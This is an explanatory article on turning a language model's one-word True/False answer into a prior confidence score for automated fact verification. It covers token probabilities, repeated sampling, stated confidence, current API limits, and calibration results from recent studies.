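# A language model's first True/False judgement as a confidence estimate in fact verification

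## What is a prior True/False judgement, and what is it used for?

Automated fact verification is the task of deciding whether a statement is true without a human judge. Most current systems pair a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text, with a search engine or a store of documents. The search finds relevant passages, and the model reads them and gives a verdict. The model also has factual knowledge from its training, which the system can use before it searches. The system asks the model whether the statement is "True" or "False". The one-word answer, given without evidence or written reasoning, is called the *bare judgement*. The system then converts this answer into a number between 0 and 1, called the *prior score*.

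The idea of using a model's own knowledge instead of a search goes back to *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* by Lee, Li and colleagues (2020). They replaced the document retriever and evidence selector in a conventional fact-checker with BERT, a language model from 2018. They tested it on FEVER, a set of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, some with alterations, and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The program hid the last named entity in a claim and BERT filled the gap. A second model then compared the completed sentence with the original claim, and a small classifier turned the comparison into a label. Accuracy was 49%, compared with 33% for guessing and 48.8% for the FEVER organisers' baseline, which did use a search. The best systems with retrieval reached 68% and 77%. Some of the errors came from the form of the query. For a claim that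 Tim Roth was born in 1961, BERT filled the gap with "London", because Wikipedia usually puts a place after "was born in". Lee and colleagues did not ask the model for "True" or "False". The probability of the word "True" became a common measure of confidence after Kadavath and colleagues used it in 2022.

### One claim on its way through a system

Verification usually starts from a longer text, often a chatbot's answer. In the common procedure, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) call "decompose-then-verify" in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, a model splits the text into claims and the system checks each one separately. A claim here is a single declarative statement that can be true or false and makes sense without its original context. Their extraction program, Claimify, works sentence by sentence. It drops unverifiable content such as opinions, sets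 aside sentences whose ambiguity the context does not resolve, and writes out the rest as standalone claims.

Microsoft's research post *Claimify* shows the program of that name processing a text on emerging markets. One sentence describes catastrophic flooding after two dams collapsed but doesn't name the place. Claimify takes the place from the surrounding sentences and produces four claims, including that the collapse of two dams caused the flooding in Derna, Libya.

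How a sentence is rewritten as a claim can change the verdict. Another of Microsoft's examples is a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries have failed to meet their obligations. If this is shortened to "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", the claim would probably fail a check, since plenty of evidence shows the organisation working to reduce barriers. With the condition restored, it would probably pass. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore treat missing context as harmful when restoring it would change the verdict. A bare judgement is open to the same error, because the model is given only the wording of the claim.

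The Derna claim now goes to the model with the question "True or False?". Suppose the prior score is 0.9. Many systems skip this step and go straight to the search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) divides that search into separate operations. Retrieval returns candidate passages, perhaps news reports on the flood. A search controller decides whether to send another query, such as one about the condition of the dams. Selection then picks at most eight passages to use as evidence. The verifier, a model that receives the claim and this evidence, outputs "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". Finally, fixed rules check the output. A "supported" verdict stands only if the verifier also marked at least one passage as supporting, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

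Errors can enter at any of these points, including the last. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that refutes it. The verifier wrote "refuted" in its reasoning but "supported" in its verdict field. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules then changed the verdict to "not enough information", also wrongly. Similar errors occurred in a test with small evidence stores, where a single search delivered the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The system wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, although the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the same claims were checked against full document collections.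 A verdict after a search is therefore also a fallible estimate, and a prior score that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

### Three uses of the prior score

A system can treat the prior score as its final verdict. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines this task strictly as estimating the probability that a claim is correct from the claim's text alone, with no web page, database or surrounding conversation. The paper's example is the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with a score of 0.98. Skipping retrieval can save from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and the result does not depend on what a search index contains. Such a system would accept the Derna claim as true, with a score of 0.9, but it could not cite a source. The model may also lack knowledge of recent events,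 rare names or specialised fields.

That weakness suggests using the score to decide whether to search. FIRE, a fact-checking system by Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), starts with no evidence, so its first decision rests on the model's knowledge alone. If the model is confident, it answers; if not, it writes a search query and decides again with the new evidence. Compared with other fact-checking frameworks, FIRE cut the cost of running language models by a factor of 7.6 on average and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better performance. Its model writes out its reasoning before deciding, so its first decision is similar to a bare True/False judgement but not identical to one.

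*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces the model's own decision with a numerical threshold. The model first uses its own knowledge to judge whether a proposed answer is True or False. The system accepts this verdict if a measure of the model's uncertainty is below a limit set beforehand using labelled examples. Otherwise, the model sees web results and judges again, and the system abstains if the uncertainty is still too high. When the model was Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and the tolerated error rate was 20%, about 45% of cases from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA needed no search.

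The prior score can also serve as a starting probability that evidence then raises or lowers. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) does this for scientific hypotheses about a dataset. The program collects repeated true/false answers from a model on a hypothesis, runs an experiment, shows the model the result and collects answers again. Suppose eight of ten answers are "true" before the experiment. The program adds one imaginary answer on each side, so that a small sample never gives complete certainty, and the starting probability is 9/12, or 0.75. If only one of ten answers is "true" after the experiment, pooling both rounds with the imaginary answers gives 10/22, or about 0.45. The program records the finding as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 0.5.

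### Bayes' rule and the two meanings of "prior"

In AutoDiscovery the model itself reports how far the experiment has shifted its answers. Probability theory offers a rule for calculating the shift. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and Bayes' rule, in its odds form, reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability of the claim given the observation. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and a search finds a kind of passage that is three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write the same rule with logarithms in *Truth in Contrast*, so that evidence adds to the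 starting value instead of multiplying it.

The literature uses "prior" in two senses, so what counts as the prior odds depends on the author. For Agarwal and colleagues, the prior is the model's estimate for a particular hypothesis before it receives the evidence. For Srey and colleagues, it is the overall share of true claims, which is the same for every claim, and any information the model has about the individual case enters through the likelihood ratio. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses both senses within a few paragraphs. Its "prior belief" comes from the model's probabilities for "True" and "False", while its "prior distribution" is a flat 0.5 for any statement. The model's estimate for a particular claim is the prior score, and the overall share of true claims is usually called the base rate.

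The base rate is the share of true claims in a collection, so it can change when claims are added or removed, even if every claim's prior score stays the same. BingCheck, a dataset of claims from a chatbot's answers, contained 3,581 true and 42 false claims after Xie and colleagues reduced its labels to two, a base rate of almost 99%. To get a more balanced test, they kept only 100 of the true claims, which lowered the base rate to 70%. A program that answered "True" to every claim would be right 99% of the time on the full set and 70% on the sample.

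### Two other quantities that resemble the prior score

Much research on confidence in language models concerns answers the model has just written, and those confidence figures do not transfer to claims from elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models identical answers to multiple-choice questions, once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked each time how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when they measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase such as "very high". A claim under verification normally comes from outside the model, so the user-message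 version is the closer comparison.

Faithfulness, meaning agreement with a given document, can also differ from truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares faithfulness with factual correctness. Suppose the question is who painted *Guernica*, the reference answer is "Picasso", and a model replies that Picasso painted it in 1937. The year is correct but isn't in the reference, so the reply counts as a hallucination under faithfulness but not under factual correctness. Conversely, a claim that repeats an error in its document is faithful but false. A verifier checks a claim against the passages it receives, so its verdict measures whether those passages support the claim. The prior score is produced without a document and is meant to estimate whether the claim is true. A disagreement between the two numbers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing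 how good the passages are.

### Measuring whether the number is any good

Prior scores can be judged on their calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. Discrimination is how well they rank true claims above false ones, whatever the scores' numerical values.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between the average score and the share of true claims in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better for both measures, and zero is best. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability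 that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some studies calculate AUROC over right and wrong answers instead of true and false claims, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Take ten claims, all scored 0.9, of which seven are true. They fall into one bin, and the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 gives an ECE of 0.2. For the Brier score, each true claim contributes 0.01 and each false one 0.81, which makes 2.5 in total and 0.25 on average. AUROC is 0.5, since every score is the same. Two changes to the scores show how the measures come apart:

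| Scores for the same ten claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for all | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the seven true, 0.8 for the three false | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The middle row is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one claim from another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that anyone can push ECE towards zero by predicting the overall average every time. The bottom row ranks the claims perfectly, but a reader who took 0.8 at face value would accept three false claims.

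The same split between AUROC and ECE appears in results from Srey and colleagues, who tested several confidence measures on true and false statements in eight languages. The probability of "True" relative to "False" had an average AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.21. A measure derived from the probability of the claim's wording had a better ECE of 0.13, but its AUROC was 0.57, not far above guessing.

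Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the score is used. A system that decides when to search can set its threshold at any value that works on labelled examples, so it mainly needs scores that separate reliable judgements from unreliable ones. Bayes' rule uses the score as the starting probability, so a poorly calibrated 0.9 distorts the result even if the ranking is excellent. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Anyone who wants to use the prior score as a probability therefore has to measure its calibration on labelled claims of the kind the system will receive.

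## How does a one-word answer become a number?

A program can turn a one-word judgement into a prior score in three ways. It can read the probability that the model gave to the word "True", ask the same question many times and count how often the model answers "True", or ask the model to state how likely the claim is. Each method needs a different kind of access to the model, and the methods can give different numbers for the same claim.

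### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In ordinary use, the program picks one token and discards the rest. A prior score can use the probabilities of "True" and "False" directly after a true-or-false question. Interfaces usually report probabilities as natural logarithms, or "logprobs", so a value of −0.105 stands for a probability of 0.90.

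The prior score is the share of "True" in the two probabilities together:

prior score = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

Softmax makes every probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so the score depends only on d, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The score equals 1 / (1 + e^−d), so a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Hou and colleagues computed this score for GPT-3.5 with the prompt "True or False?" followed by the claim.

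The division matters because the model can also start its reply with some other word, such as "This" or "The". Three claims with invented numbers show the effect:

| Claim | p(True) | p(False) | All other words | Prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.9975 | 0.80 |

The model favours "True" over "False" by six to one for claim A, but p(True) alone would suggest that it leans towards rejecting the claim. Ranking by p(True) would also wrongly place B above A. The score can still mislead, as claim C shows. Its score of 0.80 rests on only 0.25% of the probability, because the model was almost certain to write something other than a verdict. It is therefore worth storing the sum p(True) + p(False) next to the score and treating the question as failed when the sum is very low.

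"True", "true" and "True" with a space in front are different tokens, so the model spreads its probability for one answer over several spellings. If "True" has 0.40, "true" 0.20, "False" 0.30 and "false" 0.02, the capitalised forms alone give 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. Adding the spellings of each answer together first gives 0.60/0.92, or 0.65. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may leave out the rarer spellings, and the program has to count those as zero.

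A different answer format avoids most of this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question, a proposed answer and two lettered options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and compared the probabilities of the letters. Listing the options makes the model unlikely to answer in other words, and the letters reduce each option to a single token.

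### When the model declines to judge

Hou and colleagues met a case like claim C with a small open version of Llama 3. The model sometimes answered the short question by writing only that it needed more context. In a longer prompt, they told the model to answer "True" if the statement was correct and "False" if it was incorrect. They also told it that it had no access to external data, and that if a statement couldn't be verified without such data, it should "regard it as false".

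With this instruction, the model always gives an answer, but "False" now covers both claims it takes to be wrong and claims it can't check from memory. Suppose one claim says that a certain village had 412 inhabitants in 1900, and another says that it did not. Exactly one of them is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A model that knows nothing about the village and follows the longer prompt will answer "False" to both, and both may score 0.1. A system that skips the search whenever the score is close to 0 or 1 would then treat the village's population as settled, even though it should look up claims like this.

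The longer prompt did not visibly worsen the ranking of claims. On three datasets of sentences written by chatbots, the AUROC of the prior score was between 0.71 and 0.76 for Llama 3 with the longer prompt and between 0.73 and 0.76 for GPT-3.5 with the short one. Because the models also differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. In a chatbot's text, details the model can't confirm may also often be invented, so "unverifiable" and "false" would largely coincide. That would not hold for claims from a local newspaper or a company's annual report.

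The numerical values are more doubtful than the ranking. Hou and colleagues interpret each score using a table of how often true and false claims fall into each range of scores. They built the table from GPT-3.5's answers to the short prompt and used it unchanged for Llama 3's answers to the longer prompt.

### Counting repeated answers

A program that can't see the model's probabilities can still estimate them by asking the same question n times, with the model sampling its words at random according to those probabilities. If k of the answers are "True", the simple estimate of the probability of "True" is k/n.

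Agarwal and colleagues use counting in AutoDiscovery. With GPT-4o they collected 30 answers per hypothesis, each in a fixed format with a single true-or-false field. They summarise the result as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values between 0 and 1:

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The prior score is the curve's mean, (1 + k)/(2 + n), where k is the number of "true" answers in n samples. The formula adds one imaginary "true" answer and one imaginary "false" answer to the real ones. With 24 "true" answers out of 30, the curve is Beta(25, 7), which has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The number of samples limits how extreme the score can be. Thirty "true" answers out of thirty give 0.97, while eight out of eight give only 0.90.

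The width of this curve measures how precisely the sample estimates the model's rate of answering "true", not the extent of the model's knowledge. If the program queried the model 3,000 times and got 2,400 "true" answers, the standard deviation would shrink from 0.07 to 0.007, although the model itself would not have changed.

Counting answers also takes many calls to give a precise estimate. If the model answers "true" with probability 0.75, the share of "true" answers in a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 0.08, so any share between 0.6 and 0.9 would be unsurprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls. Reading the token probabilities gives the same quantity in one call, without sampling error.

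Refusals cause the same problem here as they do with token probabilities. If 15 replies are "True", 3 are "False" and 12 are refusals, the score is 0.83 when the program divides by the 18 verdicts and 0.50 when it divides by all 30 replies. The first figure corresponds to the normalised score, and it also means little without the response rate.

### Do two options overstate the model's belief?

In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues revised the procedure because they had concluded that a choice between true and false overstates the model's belief. The model now chooses between "definitely false", "maybe false", "uncertain", "maybe true" and "definitely true", which the program counts as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In their example, a model that gives a hypothesis a 0.75 probability of being true is more likely to answer "true" than "false" in each round. Since the rounds are independent, Agarwal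 and colleagues expect the resulting distribution to systematically overestimate the belief.

The conclusion doesn't follow from that argument. If each answer is "true" with probability 0.75, the expected share of "true" answers is 0.75, however many independent rounds there are. k/n will be higher in some samples and lower in others, but on average it equals the token probability, which makes it an unbiased estimate.

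This holds only if the program samples from the model's probabilities as they are, and AutoDiscovery did not. It ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting T by which the program divides all logits before applying softmax. At 1 nothing changes, and lower values favour the more probable words. The odds of "True" against "False" rise to the power 1/T:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

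A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, these become 3^(1/0.7), about 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83. The two imaginary answers pull the average score after 30 samples back to about 0.81. So the temperature caused AutoDiscovery's counts to overstate a belief of 0.75. The same setting turns 0.9 into 0.96 and 0.25 into 0.17, pushing probabilities away from 0.5. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have removed the bias without any new answer options. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence of a model trained on human feedback with a temperature of 2.5, which has the opposite effect and turns 0.99 into 0.86.

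A better argument for the revision is that a model limited to two answers may overstate its confidence. A person who is 75% sure of something and has to say either "true" or "false" will say "true" every time, so a count of their answers would show 100%. If a model answers in this way, the token probability is already too high, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the error. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the error to the narrow range of possible answers, which fits this explanation, but they report no measurements of how far off the two-option scores were.

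Five options also weaken the effect of temperature. For example, a model that would answer "maybe true" 60% of the time, "definitely true" 30% and "uncertain" 10% has an average of 0.80. At a temperature of 0.7, the most common answer becomes even more common, but it counts as 0.75 rather than 1, and the average stays at 0.80. The drawback is that the developers chose the scale. A model may say "maybe true" of anything from slightly likely to very likely, and the program records 0.75 in each case.

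The revision also lets the model reply "cannot comment". Agarwal and colleagues wanted to distinguish a model that knows of strong evidence on each side from one that knows nothing relevant, since both lead to a score of 0.5. Thirty answers of "uncertain" add 15 to each side and give Beta(16, 16), a fairly narrow curve around 0.5. If abstentions add nothing to either side, as the description implies, thirty replies of "cannot comment" leave the flat curve Beta(1, 1), whose mean is also 0.5. The width of the curve now reflects something about the model's knowledge, which it did not under the old procedure, but a system that stores only the mean cannot tell the two cases apart.

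A model given a "cannot comment" option may not use it at the right moments. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last choice in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. Their largest model picked the option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. The comparison is imperfect because "none of the above" is a claim about the other answers, not an abstention, and the models date from 2022. Still, the result suggests checking on labelled claims how often the model answers "cannot comment" when it has no basis for a judgement.

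### Asking for a stated confidence

The third method is to ask the model for the number. The prompt might read "How likely is it that this claim is true? Answer with a percentage", and a reply of "85%" becomes a prior score of 0.85. This works with any chatbot and takes a single call.

The meaning of the percentage depends on how the question is worded. If the prompt asks for a verdict and then for the model's confidence in that verdict, "False, 90%" means a prior score of 0.10. A program that stores the 90 without the verdict will record a confident rejection as a confident acceptance. Asking directly for the probability that the claim is true avoids the conversion.

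A model generates a stated percentage token by token, like any other text. The percentage can therefore change from one run to the next, and averaging several runs reduces this variation. It also may not match the token probabilities. For example, a model may assign "True" a probability of 0.99 and then give 80% as its confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues first trained a model to state how confidently it could answer a question, in steps of ten from 0% to 100%. They hoped this ability would carry over to new kinds of questions, but they saw no major gains and switched to an additional output of the network that gives the number directly.

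In Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, the stated numbers belong to arguments. The model writes arguments for and against a claim without consulting outside sources, and then rates the strength of each. A fixed formula combines the ratings with a starting value for the claim, and a result above 0.5 counts as "True". If the support is stronger than the opposition, the formula is:

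result = start + (1 − start) × (support − opposition)

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, with a supporting argument rated 0.85 and an opposing one rated 0.70. From a starting value of 0.5, these ratings would raise the claim's score only to 0.575. The example's final score is 0.75, which requires a starting value of about 0.71. Most of that score would come from the starting value, so rating the arguments still requires a prior score for the claim itself. The result is also no longer based on a bare judgement, because the model has written out arguments first.

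### What current interfaces allow

A developer can use all three methods with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer's own program runs the model and can read the probability of every token. Hou and colleagues could do this with Llama 3 on a single graphics processor.

Companies that offer their models only over the internet decide which numbers to return, and the newest models return fewer than their predecessors. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that developers using Google's Gemini models could see the probability of the chosen token and its top alternatives. A year later, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two models named in the title. According to the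 reply, the 3.X models intentionally no longer return token probabilities.

OpenAI's interface has changed in a similar way. In spring 2026, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models and still received token probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to "none". GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at first returned a server error when users requested two or more, but a later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20.

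The number of alternative tokens the interface returns matters a great deal for a prior score. If the model writes "True" and the interface returns only that token, p(False) is missing, so the program can't normalise and can only set limits on the score. When "True" has a probability of 0.92, at most 0.08 is left for "False", so the score lies between 0.92 and 1. When "True" has a probability of 0.30, the score could be anything from 0.30 to 1.

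OpenAI no longer lets developers read token probabilities from its current models. *Using GPT-6.2* requires developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol to leave out the settings for token probabilities and temperature. Those who previously set the reasoning effort to "none" or "minimal" should use "low" instead.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes similar restrictions. Requests to these models must omit the temperature, and the list of basic settings has none for token probabilities. Developers can't turn off the reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking. They also can't write the first words of the reply, which used to be a way to make sure the next word was a verdict. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, always has thinking enabled too.

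### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning changes what a token probability would mean even where an interface still returned it. By the time the model writes "True", it has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning, and the final word merely repeats it. The overall probability of the answer is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have followed:

p(True) = sum over all reasonings r of p(r) × p(True | r)

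If 70% of a model's possible lines of reasoning support a claim and 30% oppose it, and the final word matches the reasoning with a probability of 0.99, a single run gives "true" a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Only many runs reveal the average, 0.70. Counting answers is therefore the natural method for reasoning models, and Agarwal and colleagues used it when they ran AutoDiscovery with OpenAI's o4-mini. They took 8 samples instead of 30 and set no temperature. With so few answers, the score stays between 0.1 and 0.9, and six "true" answers out of eight give a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

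Without control over the temperature, developers also can't know whether the counts are unbiased. A user in the OpenAI forum thread wrote that earlier GPT-5 models ran with a fixed "top_p" of 0.98. This setting limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 98% probability. If "True" had a probability of 0.985, "False" would never appear, however often a developer repeated the question.

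Programs that expect a one-word answer often limit the reply to a few tokens. With Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning counts towards that limit, so the request can end before the model has written any answer. In Anthropic's tests, prompts such as "answer directly without deliberating" failed to stop the model from thinking at medium effort and above. At lower effort, the model itself determines whether to reason and may skip it for an easy question.

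A stated confidence needs none of these settings and is the cheapest option with such a model, at one call per claim. Like the counts, it comes after reasoning, so neither score is based on a bare judgement in the strict sense. Both are still prior scores, because the model has received no evidence. Developers who want a bare judgement can run an open-weight model for this step alone. The score then reflects that model's knowledge, which may be more limited than the verifier's.

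## How far can the number be trusted?

In 2022, a large model that had only been pretrained to predict text gave fairly well-calibrated answers to true-or-false questions. Chatbots go through further training, which tends to make their scores too extreme. Adjusting the scores using labelled claims can correct part of this error, but the correction depends on the share of claims that are true and may fail on other kinds of claims.

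### From pretrained models to chatbots

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice questions in BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. For each question, they took the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one and asked the model whether each was true or false, so half of the proposed answers were correct. The largest model's probabilities matched the share of correct answers well, except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident. The smaller models were less well calibrated.

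The exception matters for fact verification because a system that skips the search in clear cases acts on these extreme scores. A random wrong option can also be easy to reject, whereas a chatbot's false claims tend to be plausible. When the models judged their own answers, calibration was poor and scores were typically close to 0.5. Calibration improved when Kadavath and colleagues put 20 worked examples from the same test into the prompt. The ranking of answers improved less, so the examples worked much like labelled claims used for recalibration.

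Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained on human ratings of their replies. Such training shifts probability towards whatever earns the most reward, and these models were very poorly calibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this in three evaluations. For a prior score, the temperature divides d, the difference between the two logits, so the corrected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/2.5)). A raw score of 0.98, for which d is 3.89, becomes 0.83.

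This correction, known as temperature scaling, leaves the order of the scores unchanged, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. It can therefore improve ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC. It also never moves a score across 0.5, so if a model gives 0.7 to a group of claims of which only 40% are true, no temperature will lower the score to 0.4.

The same temperature worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that the training had exaggerated the probabilities fairly uniformly. However, Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the problem persists partly because most benchmarks give zero points for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer, so developers who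 train for high benchmark results reward confident guessing.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises what Tian and colleagues found in 2023. In models trained on human feedback, the confidence percentage a model states can be better calibrated than its damaged token probabilities, but simply asking for a percentage still produces overconfident figures.

### Scores for true and false statements

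The most direct recent test comes from Srey and colleagues, who scored claims rather than a model's own answers. They used 6,085 short statements on six topics, each in eight languages, for a total of 48,680. They tested 12 pretrained models from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the developers' instruction-tuned version of each. Every prompt gave the statement and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False".

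The plain probability of "True" had a mean ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the normalised score. The normalised score contained information about truth, with an AUROC of 0.69. Taken at face value, though, it was less accurate than giving every claim a score of 0.5, which would get a Brier score of 0.25 compared with 0.27 for the normalised score.

Srey and colleagues propose reversing the question. The program measures how probable the claim's wording is after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after the same introduction with "false". It then compares the two:

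E = (ln p(claim | "true") − ln p(claim | "false")) / number of tokens

score = 1 / (1 + e^−E)

The program averages E over five pairs of introductions before it computes the score. A rare name or a clumsy phrase makes the wording less probable under both introductions, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. The mean ECE was 0.12 and the Brier score 0.24. The AUROC was 0.69, no better than for the normalised score.

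Part of the improvement in ECE occurs only because the scores stay near 0.5, the share of true claims in the collection. In Hindi, the reversed question had an ECE of only 0.06, but its AUROC was 0.58 and its Brier score was 0.248, almost the same as a constant score of 0.5 would get. It ranked claims best in English, with an AUROC of 0.78, but its ECE there was higher, at 0.16.

The averages also conceal how much depends on the way a developer runs the model:

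| Model and prompt format | Normalised score: ECE | Normalised score: AUROC | Reversed question: ECE | Reversed question: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, plain text | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Pretrained, chat format | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Tuned, plain text | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Tuned, chat format | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The overall means quoted above match the average of these rows if the pretrained models in chat format are excluded. In chat format, which chatbots normally use, the normalised score was barely better than guessing, but the reversed question still ranked claims to some extent.

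For the tuned models in chat format, the plain probability of "True" had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50. If half the claims are true, a probability near 0 for every claim would produce that error. The models had probably put nearly all their probability on words other than a verdict, in which case the prompt largely caused the error. The same models ranked claims quite well when the prompt was plain text.

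The test uses short statements that each contain a single fact, and the largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. Srey and colleagues consider it plausible that the results extend to much larger models, but they did not test any.

### Stated confidence in larger models

Recent studies of the large commercial models measure stated confidence, mostly in answers the model chose itself. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that the answers do not end up in training data. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others ask for exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain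 kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The model replies with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer is correct. Each model answered every question three times.

Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. That comparison is a little unfair to models that know many of the answers, because 25% would understate their accuracy. The last column below therefore gives the Brier score each model would have had by always stating its own average accuracy.

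| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

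Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was informative, though too low in all four categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done equally well by stating 69% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better by giving a constant figure. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question reached a Brier score of 0.105.

Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the comparison, so a developer cannot assume that an update preserves calibration. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121).

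*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. Models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, but most were underconfident on science questions, which were easy for them. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

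Michael and colleagues wanted to vary only difficulty, so they had models predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also estimated the chance that the prediction would be within a given number of years of the truth, and the researchers took the actual chance from official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the average estimate was 34%, when the actual chance was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, it was 81%, when the actual chance was 92%. Reasoning models' estimates followed difficulty much more closely, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, against 0.15 for the other models.

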